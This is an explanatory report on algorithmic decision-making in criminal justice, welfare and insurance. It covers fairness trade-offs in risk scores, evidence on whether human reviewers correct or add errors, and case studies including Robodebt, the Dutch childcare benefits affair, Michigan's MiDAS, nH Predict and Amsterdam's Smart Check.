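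Changing the tool to remove this inequality creates another. To bring Group A's false positive rate down to 20% while still catching 70% of its reoffenders, 78% of the people the tool flags in that group would have to be reoffenders, compared with 60% in Group B. A judge would then have to read the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group. If the share of flagged people who reoffend stays at 60% in both groups instead, the tool can catch only 30% of Group A's reoffenders at that false positive rate. When groups reoffend at different rates, all three measures can match only in special cases, such as when the tool's flags are never wrong.

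Which measure to give up is a moral and political choice. A defendant who wouldn't reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge acting on a flag wants it to mean the same thing for everyone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that studies of these tools mostly report whether a score predicts equally well across groups and less often compare error rates. Of eleven studies in one review, most found similar performance across racial groups and three found worse performance for defendants of colour, but the results might have been different if the researchers had compared false positives.

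This is not a reason to prefer human judges, because the identity applies to any yes-or-no prediction, including one a judge makes in her head. A score just makes the error rates easier to calculate. The base rate may also be unreliable. If p measures arrests, part of the gap between 50% and 30% may reflect where the police were looking.

### Judging the person or the group

Some people object to statistical decisions however accurate they are, because they believe each person is owed a judgement of her own case. Imagine a defendant who missed a court date two years ago because she was in hospital. A risk score counts the missed date, and people with her record fail to appear, say, 35% of the time. She may object that the score ignores why she missed the date, and also that a court shouldn't jail her for what other people did, even if the score included every fact about her.

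The usual reply is that human judges generalise too. A judge who releases her because of the hospital is assuming that people with good excuses usually come back. Judges may also consider less of each case than they think. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment in which a rule with two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

Manchanda and colleagues found that a short decision tree, a sequence of at most five yes-or-no questions, could reproduce at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of the 21 Texas magistrates. But the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so always refusing one would have matched most decisions. The 85% also excludes the cases that no good formula could explain, which made up 2% to 33% of a magistrate's cases, depending on the magistrate.

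The excluded cases are more relevant to the defendant with the hospital record. When the researchers read the files for a sample of them, they found that each involved an error in the data, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that came up in the case but wasn't in the database. So the magistrate did sometimes respond to something particular about the person. A formula working from the database alone would have missed this information, though that doesn't show that the magistrate's decisions were better. Manchanda and colleagues don't propose replacing judges, and they think people will always be needed to deal with wrong records and unusual circumstances.

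The reply weakens the claim that human judges treat everyone as unique, but the defendant still needs a way to bring up the hospital. A hearing gives her that chance, unlike a score based on nine recorded facts. A language model, though, could read the hospital's letter. If it weighed the letter as well as a judge would, her complaint about the missing fact would no longer apply. She might still believe that only another person should be able to send her to jail, and a lower error rate wouldn't give her a reason to change her mind.

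## Does human review catch the system's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a system's mistakes, but they also overturn correct results, which can do more harm than their corrections do good. In experiments, people working with an AI system have on average performed worse than the better of the two alone. Review has helped most where people were better at the task than the system or had relevant information that it lacked.

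### What a reviewer needs

Take the defendant who missed a court date because she was in hospital. A risk score counts the missed date against her, and a judge sees the score before deciding whether to jail her. To correct the score, he needs:

- independent information, such as the hospital's letter, because the score and the facts behind it won't tell him that anything is missing
- time to read the letter and hear the defendant
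- competence, which includes knowing what the score leaves out and telling a relevant fact from a distracting one
- authority to release her against the recommendation
- no penalty for doing so

Official policies tend to focus on who has the authority to decide. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, guidance and court rulings. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that people keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, though legal tests have developed since.

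Overseers' written power to overrule the system can also be limited to certain cases. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the EU's AI Act into questions for employers. These include whether overseers can correct a misread resume or adjust a ranking outside a predefined list of exceptional cases, and whether more than one person oversees each case.

Penalties can be informal. A judge may expect more blame for a crime committed by someone she released if a tool had advised against the release. The economist Alex Albright studied bail hearings in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation may shield judges from some of the blame for a mistake.

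*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges had full legal authority to overrule the tool throughout.

### Errors corrected and errors added

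Suppose a benefits agency's tool makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. Reviewers check every case and correct 40% of the errors, which is 200, so 300 remain. They also overturn 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 285 errors. The agency ends up with 585 errors, 85 more than if nobody had checked.

These reviewers can do more harm than good even though they seem careful, leaving 97% of the tool's correct results alone. Correct results outnumber errors by 19 to one, so wrongly overriding even a small share of them can outweigh fixing a large share of the errors. The table varies only the rate of wrong overrides.

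| Correct results wrongly overturned | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 2% | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 1% | 200 | 95 | 395 |

Review reduces the number of errors once the rate falls below about 2.1%. Its effect also depends on the quality of the tool, so the same reviewers can improve a poor tool's results but worsen a good one's. If the tool had made 1,000 errors, the original reviewers, with their 3% rate, would have cut them to 870.

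An error count gives every error the same weight, but an agency might not want to. If the 200 corrections restore benefits to people who need them and the 285 new errors are mostly payments to people who narrowly fail to qualify, 585 errors could be better than 500. If reviewers mostly add wrongful refusals, the result is worse than it looks from the total.

An agency can estimate both rates by slipping cases with known answers into the reviewers' queue. This works well for errors such as a misread date or a payslip attached to the wrong file, but much less well in hiring, where the right answer is often unknown.

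### Following the system too readily

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, lowers the share of errors that reviewers correct. Green distinguishes two forms. A caseworker makes an error of commission if they stop a payment because the tool flagged the claimant, even though a payslip in the file shows the flag is wrong. They make an error of omission if they miss an obvious problem because the tool raised no alert.

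Experts are also prone to trusting automated systems too much. In an evaluation Green cites, London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were.

Reviewers leave some mistakes uncorrected partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI while annotating data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A recruiter faces a similar obstacle if accepting a rejection takes one click but reversing it requires writing a paragraph.

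Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a biased hiring tool. They analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 Americans recruited online. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three people to interview. Four candidates, two white and two from another group, were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Choosing three of the four qualified candidates therefore always favoured one group.

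With no AI advice, participants favoured the white candidates for high-status jobs about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the two white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other two. When the AI's bias was milder, based on the behaviour of real language models, participants favoured each group at roughly the rate the AI did.

Participants who followed the AI didn't choose worse candidates, since all four were equally good, and no single scenario proved that the advice was biased, because the pattern appears only across many decisions. But real discrimination can take the same form, with each rejection defensible by itself, so a recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time would have trouble stopping it. Most participants weren't professional recruiters, though an exploratory analysis found no sign that hiring experience made a difference.

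Some participants first took a test of their unconscious racial associations, as some workplace bias courses require. They seemed up to 13% more willing to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

### Rejecting advice selectively

Reviewers can also overrule a system too readily. They may show algorithm aversion, a general reluctance to take a machine's advice, or selective rejection, which means discarding advice that conflicts with their own views. Either can lead them to overturn more correct results.

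The European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for both in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

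About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told those who got advice which kind of AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but neither very much. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Even so, those with the generic AI favoured men, while those deciding alone somewhat favoured women and those with the fair AI showed no gender bias. The fair AI didn't remove the nationality bias.

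Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred, but their figures only partly support this. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices, but no more with AI advice than without it. The AI therefore seems to have left their prejudices as strong as before, and there is no sign that they used it to discriminate more precisely.

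Differences between the tasks probably explain much of why people followed biased advice up to 90% of the time in one experiment and largely ignored advice in the other. Wilson's participants chose among near-identical candidates, so a recommendation could easily sway them. The European professionals first stated which characteristics they cared about, then chose between applicants who differed in age, education and income.

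*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in real pretrial hearings also invoked risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrule recommendations to release people, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

#### Judges who overrule risk scores

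The best field evidence on whether overrides improve accuracy comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and early 2020. The judges saw a risk score, a recommendation and a report on each defendant, and could overrule the recommendation.

A judge may overrule a tool because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with an algorithm set to the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they compared that group with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. If more of the judge's group missed court or were arrested again, her disagreements with the algorithm had made the decisions less accurate.

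As in the New York study, Angelova and colleagues used the almost random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Their result depends heavily on this step, because simple best-case and worst-case assumptions would only place the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm somewhere between 0 and 98%. Several other estimation methods did give results similar to theirs.

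By the main estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who often overruled hiring recommendations made worse hires.

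### Where review has helped

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey about setting bail, they gave more weight than the weaker judges to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race.

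After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for serious violence, the weaker judges also became more likely to jail unrelated low-risk defendants. The better and weaker judges had similar ages and years of experience, so a court would have trouble telling them apart from their resumes. The one notable difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

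Extra information helps only reviewers who can use it, but review can be pointless without it. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that radiologists given an algorithm's predictions did not make more correct decisions on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient.

The evidence is more encouraging from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. According to Green, an evaluation found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The county trained its staff and required a written reason and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Staff also presumably knew what the caller had alleged, which a score based on past records can miss. The extra effort of writing a reason discourages people from correcting mistakes, but it may also discourage careless overrides.

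#### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the widest evidence on when review works. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

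| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks only | −0.27 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The first row shows that when an organisation has to keep a person in charge, giving that person an AI's advice improved the results on average. If the AI was better than the person, an organisation that could let it decide alone would usually have lost accuracy by adding a person.

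One set of experiments shows the contrast well because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks and the participants came from the same pool.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Participants who could recognise a bird could see when the AI had misidentified it. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, participants did barely better than chance and were presumably little better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

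Institutions usually buy a tool because they expect it to be more accurate than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. The worse those staff are at the original task, the less reason there is to rely on them to check the tool, even though the case for using it is stronger.

Results varied widely around the averages, and many of the tasks were far simpler than deciding a benefit claim. The experiments also predate today's language models, so the relative performance of people and AI may have changed on many tasks. If AI now outperforms people more often, the pattern in these results would make human review harder to justify on accuracy alone.

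#### Changing how people review

Explanations are the most popular remedy but one of the least successful. Neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference across Vaccaro's experiments. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, cites research finding that explanations made people accept more recommendations, including wrong ones. It also cites evidence that showing sources can help people reject a language model's wrong answers. A source lets readers check the answer, whereas an explanation may only make it more persuasive.

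Another approach is to require reviewers to make a preliminary decision before they see the system's. Green considers this promising, and *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that interventions like this, which make people stop and think, reduce over-reliance, although people like them less. They also take more time. Training can reduce automation bias, but Green reports that it doesn't eliminate the bias.

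Feedback might also help, since reviewers who never learn which of their overrides were mistakes are unlikely to make fewer such mistakes. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they didn't get enough feedback to judge how well they or the AI had done, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule it.

Institutions could also divide the work between people and AI, so that people don't have to second-guess a complete decision. Only three of Vaccaro's 106 experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. The combined result of those three was positive (g = 0.22) but far from statistically significant. The Philippine hiring experiment divided the work in a similar way.

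### A person to question

Review may be worth having even if it doesn't reduce errors. When a judge jails the defendant with the hospital record, she or her lawyer can ask him why, and a higher court can examine his answer. Wilson and colleagues list accountability and reasoning that people can challenge among the reasons for keeping a person involved. Someone who values these might accept 585 errors instead of the machine's 500 so that people can get a hearing.

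The argument works only if the reviewer made the decision and can explain it accurately. The British manager who glanced at the red-rated applicants can be asked why they were rejected, but he has no reasons of his own to give. Even a conscientious reviewer may be wrong about what influenced her. Wilson's participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates. If questioned, many could have sincerely denied that the AI affected their choices.

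Green's stronger objection is that review can supply someone to blame instead of a safeguard. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the officers who had used the match, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could certainly have investigated better. But they hadn't chosen to use a system with that record, and the people who had chosen it could point to human review as the thing that failed. (The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has described the same pattern in accidents with automated machinery.)

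The promise of review can also make a doubtful tool easier to approve. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, the concern about errors that the judge's discretion was supposed to resolve returns.

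Green would restrict the use of algorithms rather than let them decide alone. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of review works, and then win public approval before it starts. The benefits agency with 585 errors would fail that test on accuracy. It could still defend its reviewers on the ground that claimants get a hearing, but it would have to show that the reviewers listen to claimants and can change the result.

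## What happened when institutions automated decisions at scale?

Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and the United States have used automated systems to accuse large numbers of people of owing money or committing fraud, and many of the accusations were false. Officials often kept using the systems for years after someone had pointed out the fault. In a newer case, patients are suing an American health insurer over a tool that predicts how long they will need care, and the courts haven't yet ruled on the main question. In another, Amsterdam tried to build a fair fraud model but abandoned it after finding that it was still biased.

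Cases like these become well known because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often automated programmes fail. But inquiries, auditors and courts have made public details that institutions normally keep private.

| System | What was at stake | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt (Australia) | Whether someone had to repay welfare benefits | Fixed rule |
| Childcare benefits (Netherlands) | Which parents to check, and how much they had to repay | Risk score learned from past cases, plus a strict repayment rule |
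| MiDAS (Michigan) | Whether a claimant had committed fraud | Mostly fixed rules |
| nH Predict (US) | How long a patient should need nursing care | Prediction from past patients' records |
| Smart Check (Amsterdam) | Which welfare applications to investigate | Risk score learned from past cases |

Robodebt and MiDAS barely count as AI, but they are relevant because the harm came mainly from what the agencies let the software do. A learned model that sends debt notices by default would put people in the same position. Its mistakes would probably take longer to find, since people could check Robodebt's sums with a calculator.

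### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover welfare benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. The social services minister proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, according to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefits depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office held only annual totals. Robodebt compared the two records, and when they didn't match, the department asked the recipient to explain. If she didn't reply or no longer had the payslips, the system could divide her annual income by 26 and assume she had earned that amount every fortnight.

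Suppose a shop worker earned A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then lost her job. The Australian tax year runs from July to June. From January to June she claimed benefits and truthfully reported earning nothing. The system spread her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have earned A$1,000 in each. To see the effect, imagine a benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rates were different.)

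| January to June | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$1,950 |

She received A$7,800, which was exactly right, but the system calculates that she owes A$5,850.

Income averaging works for someone whose earnings never change. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed government data for the royal commission, found that hardly any recipients had such steady earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he writes that students were especially unlikely to have steady earnings, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

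The method was also unlawful. A lawyer interviewed by the Law Society Journal explains that the agency had to be satisfied that someone had been overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an annual figure can't establish. Officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement.

The robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

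The fault was publicly known well before the government acted on it. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Whiteford says he warned about averaging in 2017, and remembers thinking that officials couldn't possibly have done it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members repeatedly struck down debts based on averaging. The scheme continued, and the government didn't stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, the month it conceded a court case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato.

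In 2020 the government agreed to refund people and settle a class action. In July 2023 the royal commission concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The Public Service Commissioner found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) investigated six people the royal commission had referred to it, and published its report more than six years after the scheme ended. Some individuals have had to answer for what they did, but taxpayers have borne nearly all of the financial cost.

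### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit and checked afterwards whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that staff got no information about why a file had scored high. They were supposed to provide human judgement, but had to start by guessing what was suspicious about the family.

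The authority then applied an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose childcare cost €10,000 a year, the benefit covered €9,000, and a mother could document only €700 of her €1,000 share. The authority could reclaim the whole €9,000 because €300 was unaccounted for. It also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it labelled grossly negligent or deliberately dishonest, a label it sometimes applied because of a missing signature or receipt.

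The model was only part of the problem. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency. Even if the model had been perfectly fair, the parents it selected would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule, so removing nationality from the score would have changed who got checked more than what happened to them afterwards.

The authority wrongly demanded money from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom ended up deep in debt. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of more than 200 families, and one of the authority's legal advisers told managers that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. The managers did not act on her advice. The wider story came out largely through the newspaper *Trouw*, the broadcaster RTL and two persistent members of parliament.

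Parents who went to court mostly lost. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed proportionate repayment. A parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

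The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the election that followed. The government promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority, itself a public body, fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case, partly because Dutch law gives state bodies immunity from prosecution for this kind of work.

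### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system decided whether unemployed people qualified for benefits and whether people who had already received benefits had committed fraud. According to Bridge Michigan, it was designed to operate without human oversight.

The fullest account of the process is in the federal appeals court's 2019 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which summarises the claimants' allegations. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used. If she didn't answer within ten days, the system determined that she had committed fraud. The claimants also alleged that MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole period when she had worked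 for only part of it, the same mistake as Robodebt's.

Fraud requires intent to deceive, and a mismatch between two records or an unanswered questionnaire doesn't establish intent. The records may also have been wrong. Government Technology reports a suspected problem in moving data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe into MiDAS, but officials would neither confirm nor deny the problem.

Three published figures give very different impressions of how often the system was wrong:

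| Cases counted | Share that did not stand |
|---|---|
| Fraud findings that people appealed | 92% |
| Some of the 53,633 fraud cases flagged between late 2013 and mid-2015 | 93% |
| Cases the agency reviewed in early 2017, from a batch of about 28,000 | 47.5% |

The first figure comes from Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the second from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the third from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). People who appeal tend to have better cases than those who don't, so the first figure may overstate the problem. The two reviews covered different batches, and neither is described as a random sample. Even by the lowest figure, though, nearly half of the people in that group had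 been wrongly accused. The usual estimate of the total number wrongly accused is at least 20,000, and Bridge Michigan puts it at 40,000.

Michigan's penalties were the harshest in the country. The state could charge four times the disputed amount on top of repayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $4,000 in benefits could owe $20,000. It took the money from people's wages and tax refunds. The state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had not given accused people adequate notice during 2014, and many therefore missed the deadline to appeal.

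According to Government Technology, agency records show that officials should have known about the data problem more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone and added a human check. *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), from FOX 17, a local broadcaster that had spent a year reporting on falsely accused claimants, describes the same change. Michigan agreed to wider reforms in 2017. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that people could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state settled for $20 million. A contract to replace the whole computer system cost $78 million.

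### nH Predict

The nH Predict case concerns Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover, mostly to Americans over 65. After a hospital stay, some patients need a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides whether to pay and for how long. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, built nH Predict to estimate the length of stay. The tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

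Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a November 2023 lawsuit alleging that the company used an AI tool, nH Predict, in place of doctors. UnitedHealth calls the allegations unfounded and says its medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

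The 90% error rate that news stories often cite for the tool comes from the complaint, which alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. On those figures, patients would have appealed 200 of every 100,000 denials and won 180. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

The best official figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US health department. It covers requests to enter a nursing facility in June 2024 and doesn't name nH Predict, so it isn't a test of the tool.

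| | Alleged in the lawsuit | Found by the inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Denials the plaintiffs attribute to nH Predict | Refusals to admit patients to nursing facilities |
| Share of denials appealed | About 0.2% | 18%, across 19 insurers |
| Share of appeals that patients won | About 90% | 97% for naviHealth's refusals, 95% overall |

The official appeal rate is far higher than the alleged one, perhaps because refusing an admission is a different decision from ending a stay. If patients appealed 18% of refusals and won 95% of those appeals, insurers reversed about 17% of all their refusals. That is a rough minimum for the share that were wrong by the insurers' own later judgement, since it assumes every unappealed refusal was correct, though some reversals may have followed new medical evidence. naviHealth refused 14% of requests, compared with 11% for insurers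 that handled their own and 9% for other contractors. But its patients may have been different, and its reversal rate was barely higher than the overall one, so these figures are stronger evidence of a problem with denials in general than with one algorithm.

US Senate investigators found that UnitedHealth refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, according to testimony held by the North Dakota Legislature (2025). The company began using the nH Predict tool in July 2019. The timing is consistent with the plaintiffs' account but doesn't show that the tool caused the increase, since the company could have tightened its policy in other ways.

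HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's predictions, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If that account is right, these staff lacked the freedom to disagree without a penalty, which a reviewer needs. UnitedHealth told reporters in 2026 that the algorithm doesn't dictate how long patients can stay, according to The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors*.

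#### What the court will decide

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that he let two contract claims continue and excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's appeals process. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The surviving claims are about whether the company kept that promise, so the outcome may not depend on whether nH Predict is accurate.

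In a further ruling, *Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota decided which documents UnitedHealth must hand over. They include records of how the nH Predict tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how much money UnitedHealth expected to save, and what the company's internal AI Review Board did. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code. The magistrate judge did not resolve the central factual dispute, which is whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions at all.

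The plaintiffs want compensation for more than the refused care. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for a review by clinicians and didn't get it. On this theory, even members who never needed a nursing facility lost money. UnitedHealth asked to add a defence that restricts lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator, and on 1 September 2026 the court allowed it to amend its answer.

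By mid-September 2026, Georgetown Law's list of filings showed no ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action or on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class status and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. The court has issued other scheduling orders since, so these dates may have changed.

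### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's officials wanted to avoid repeating the childcare affair. The city's Smart Check system helped staff choose which new welfare applications to investigate for possible errors or fraud. It didn't refuse anyone a benefit, but an investigation can be intrusive and can delay a payment that someone needs for rent.

Amsterdam followed much of the experts' advice. Its entry in the public algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a privacy assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a machine-learning model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor so that staff can see what raised a score. According to a blog post, The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the model used 15 factors and excluded sensitive ones such as nationality.

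Although the model left out nationality, in testing it wrongly flagged migrants and men too often, because other facts about a person can stand in for the missing ones. The developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less, until the groups looked more equal. The city then tried the model on real applications, and according to the same blog, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often.

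MIT Technology Review investigated the project in 2025 with Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw*. It writes that the city found the system was still neither fair nor effective in the pilot. The register gives September 2023 as the end date. The journalists used a public records request to get several versions of the algorithm and data on its results, so outsiders could check the city's account.

The reversal of the bias suggests that correcting such a model once before launch may not be enough, because weights chosen to balance the groups in old investigations may not balance them among new applicants. A model like Smart Check also has to be useful as well as fair. If it finds no more real problems than caseworkers do, it has no benefit to outweigh its mistakes.

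Still, the people harmed were applicants in a pilot, and the city stopped without a court order or a parliamentary inquiry. It had tested for bias, and someone with the power to end the project acted on the results. The pilot also exposed a problem that tests on old data had missed, which is a good reason to run a pilot even after a model passes those tests.

### What recurs

The three government programmes that did the most damage all made the accused person disprove the accusation. Australians had to find payslips from years earlier, Dutch parents had to document every payment, and Michigan claimants had to answer a questionnaire they might never have seen. Once an agency no longer has to prove a debt, it can collect money on a false match without spending an investigator's time, so it has much less reason to find out how many of its matches are false. UnitedHealth's patients similarly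 had to appeal while recovering from an injury or pay for the care themselves.

All of these people could appeal in principle. In Michigan and in the American insurance cases, those who did usually won, but a successful appeal changed one decision and left the process as it was. Australian tribunals could reject averaging repeatedly while the department kept using it for everyone else. In the Netherlands, however, the courts themselves accepted the harsh rule for years. An institution that counted its lost appeals would have had an early warning, and Michigan's 92% was a clear one. HHS OIG recommended that the agency running Medicare regularly collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled each one, to spot such patterns.

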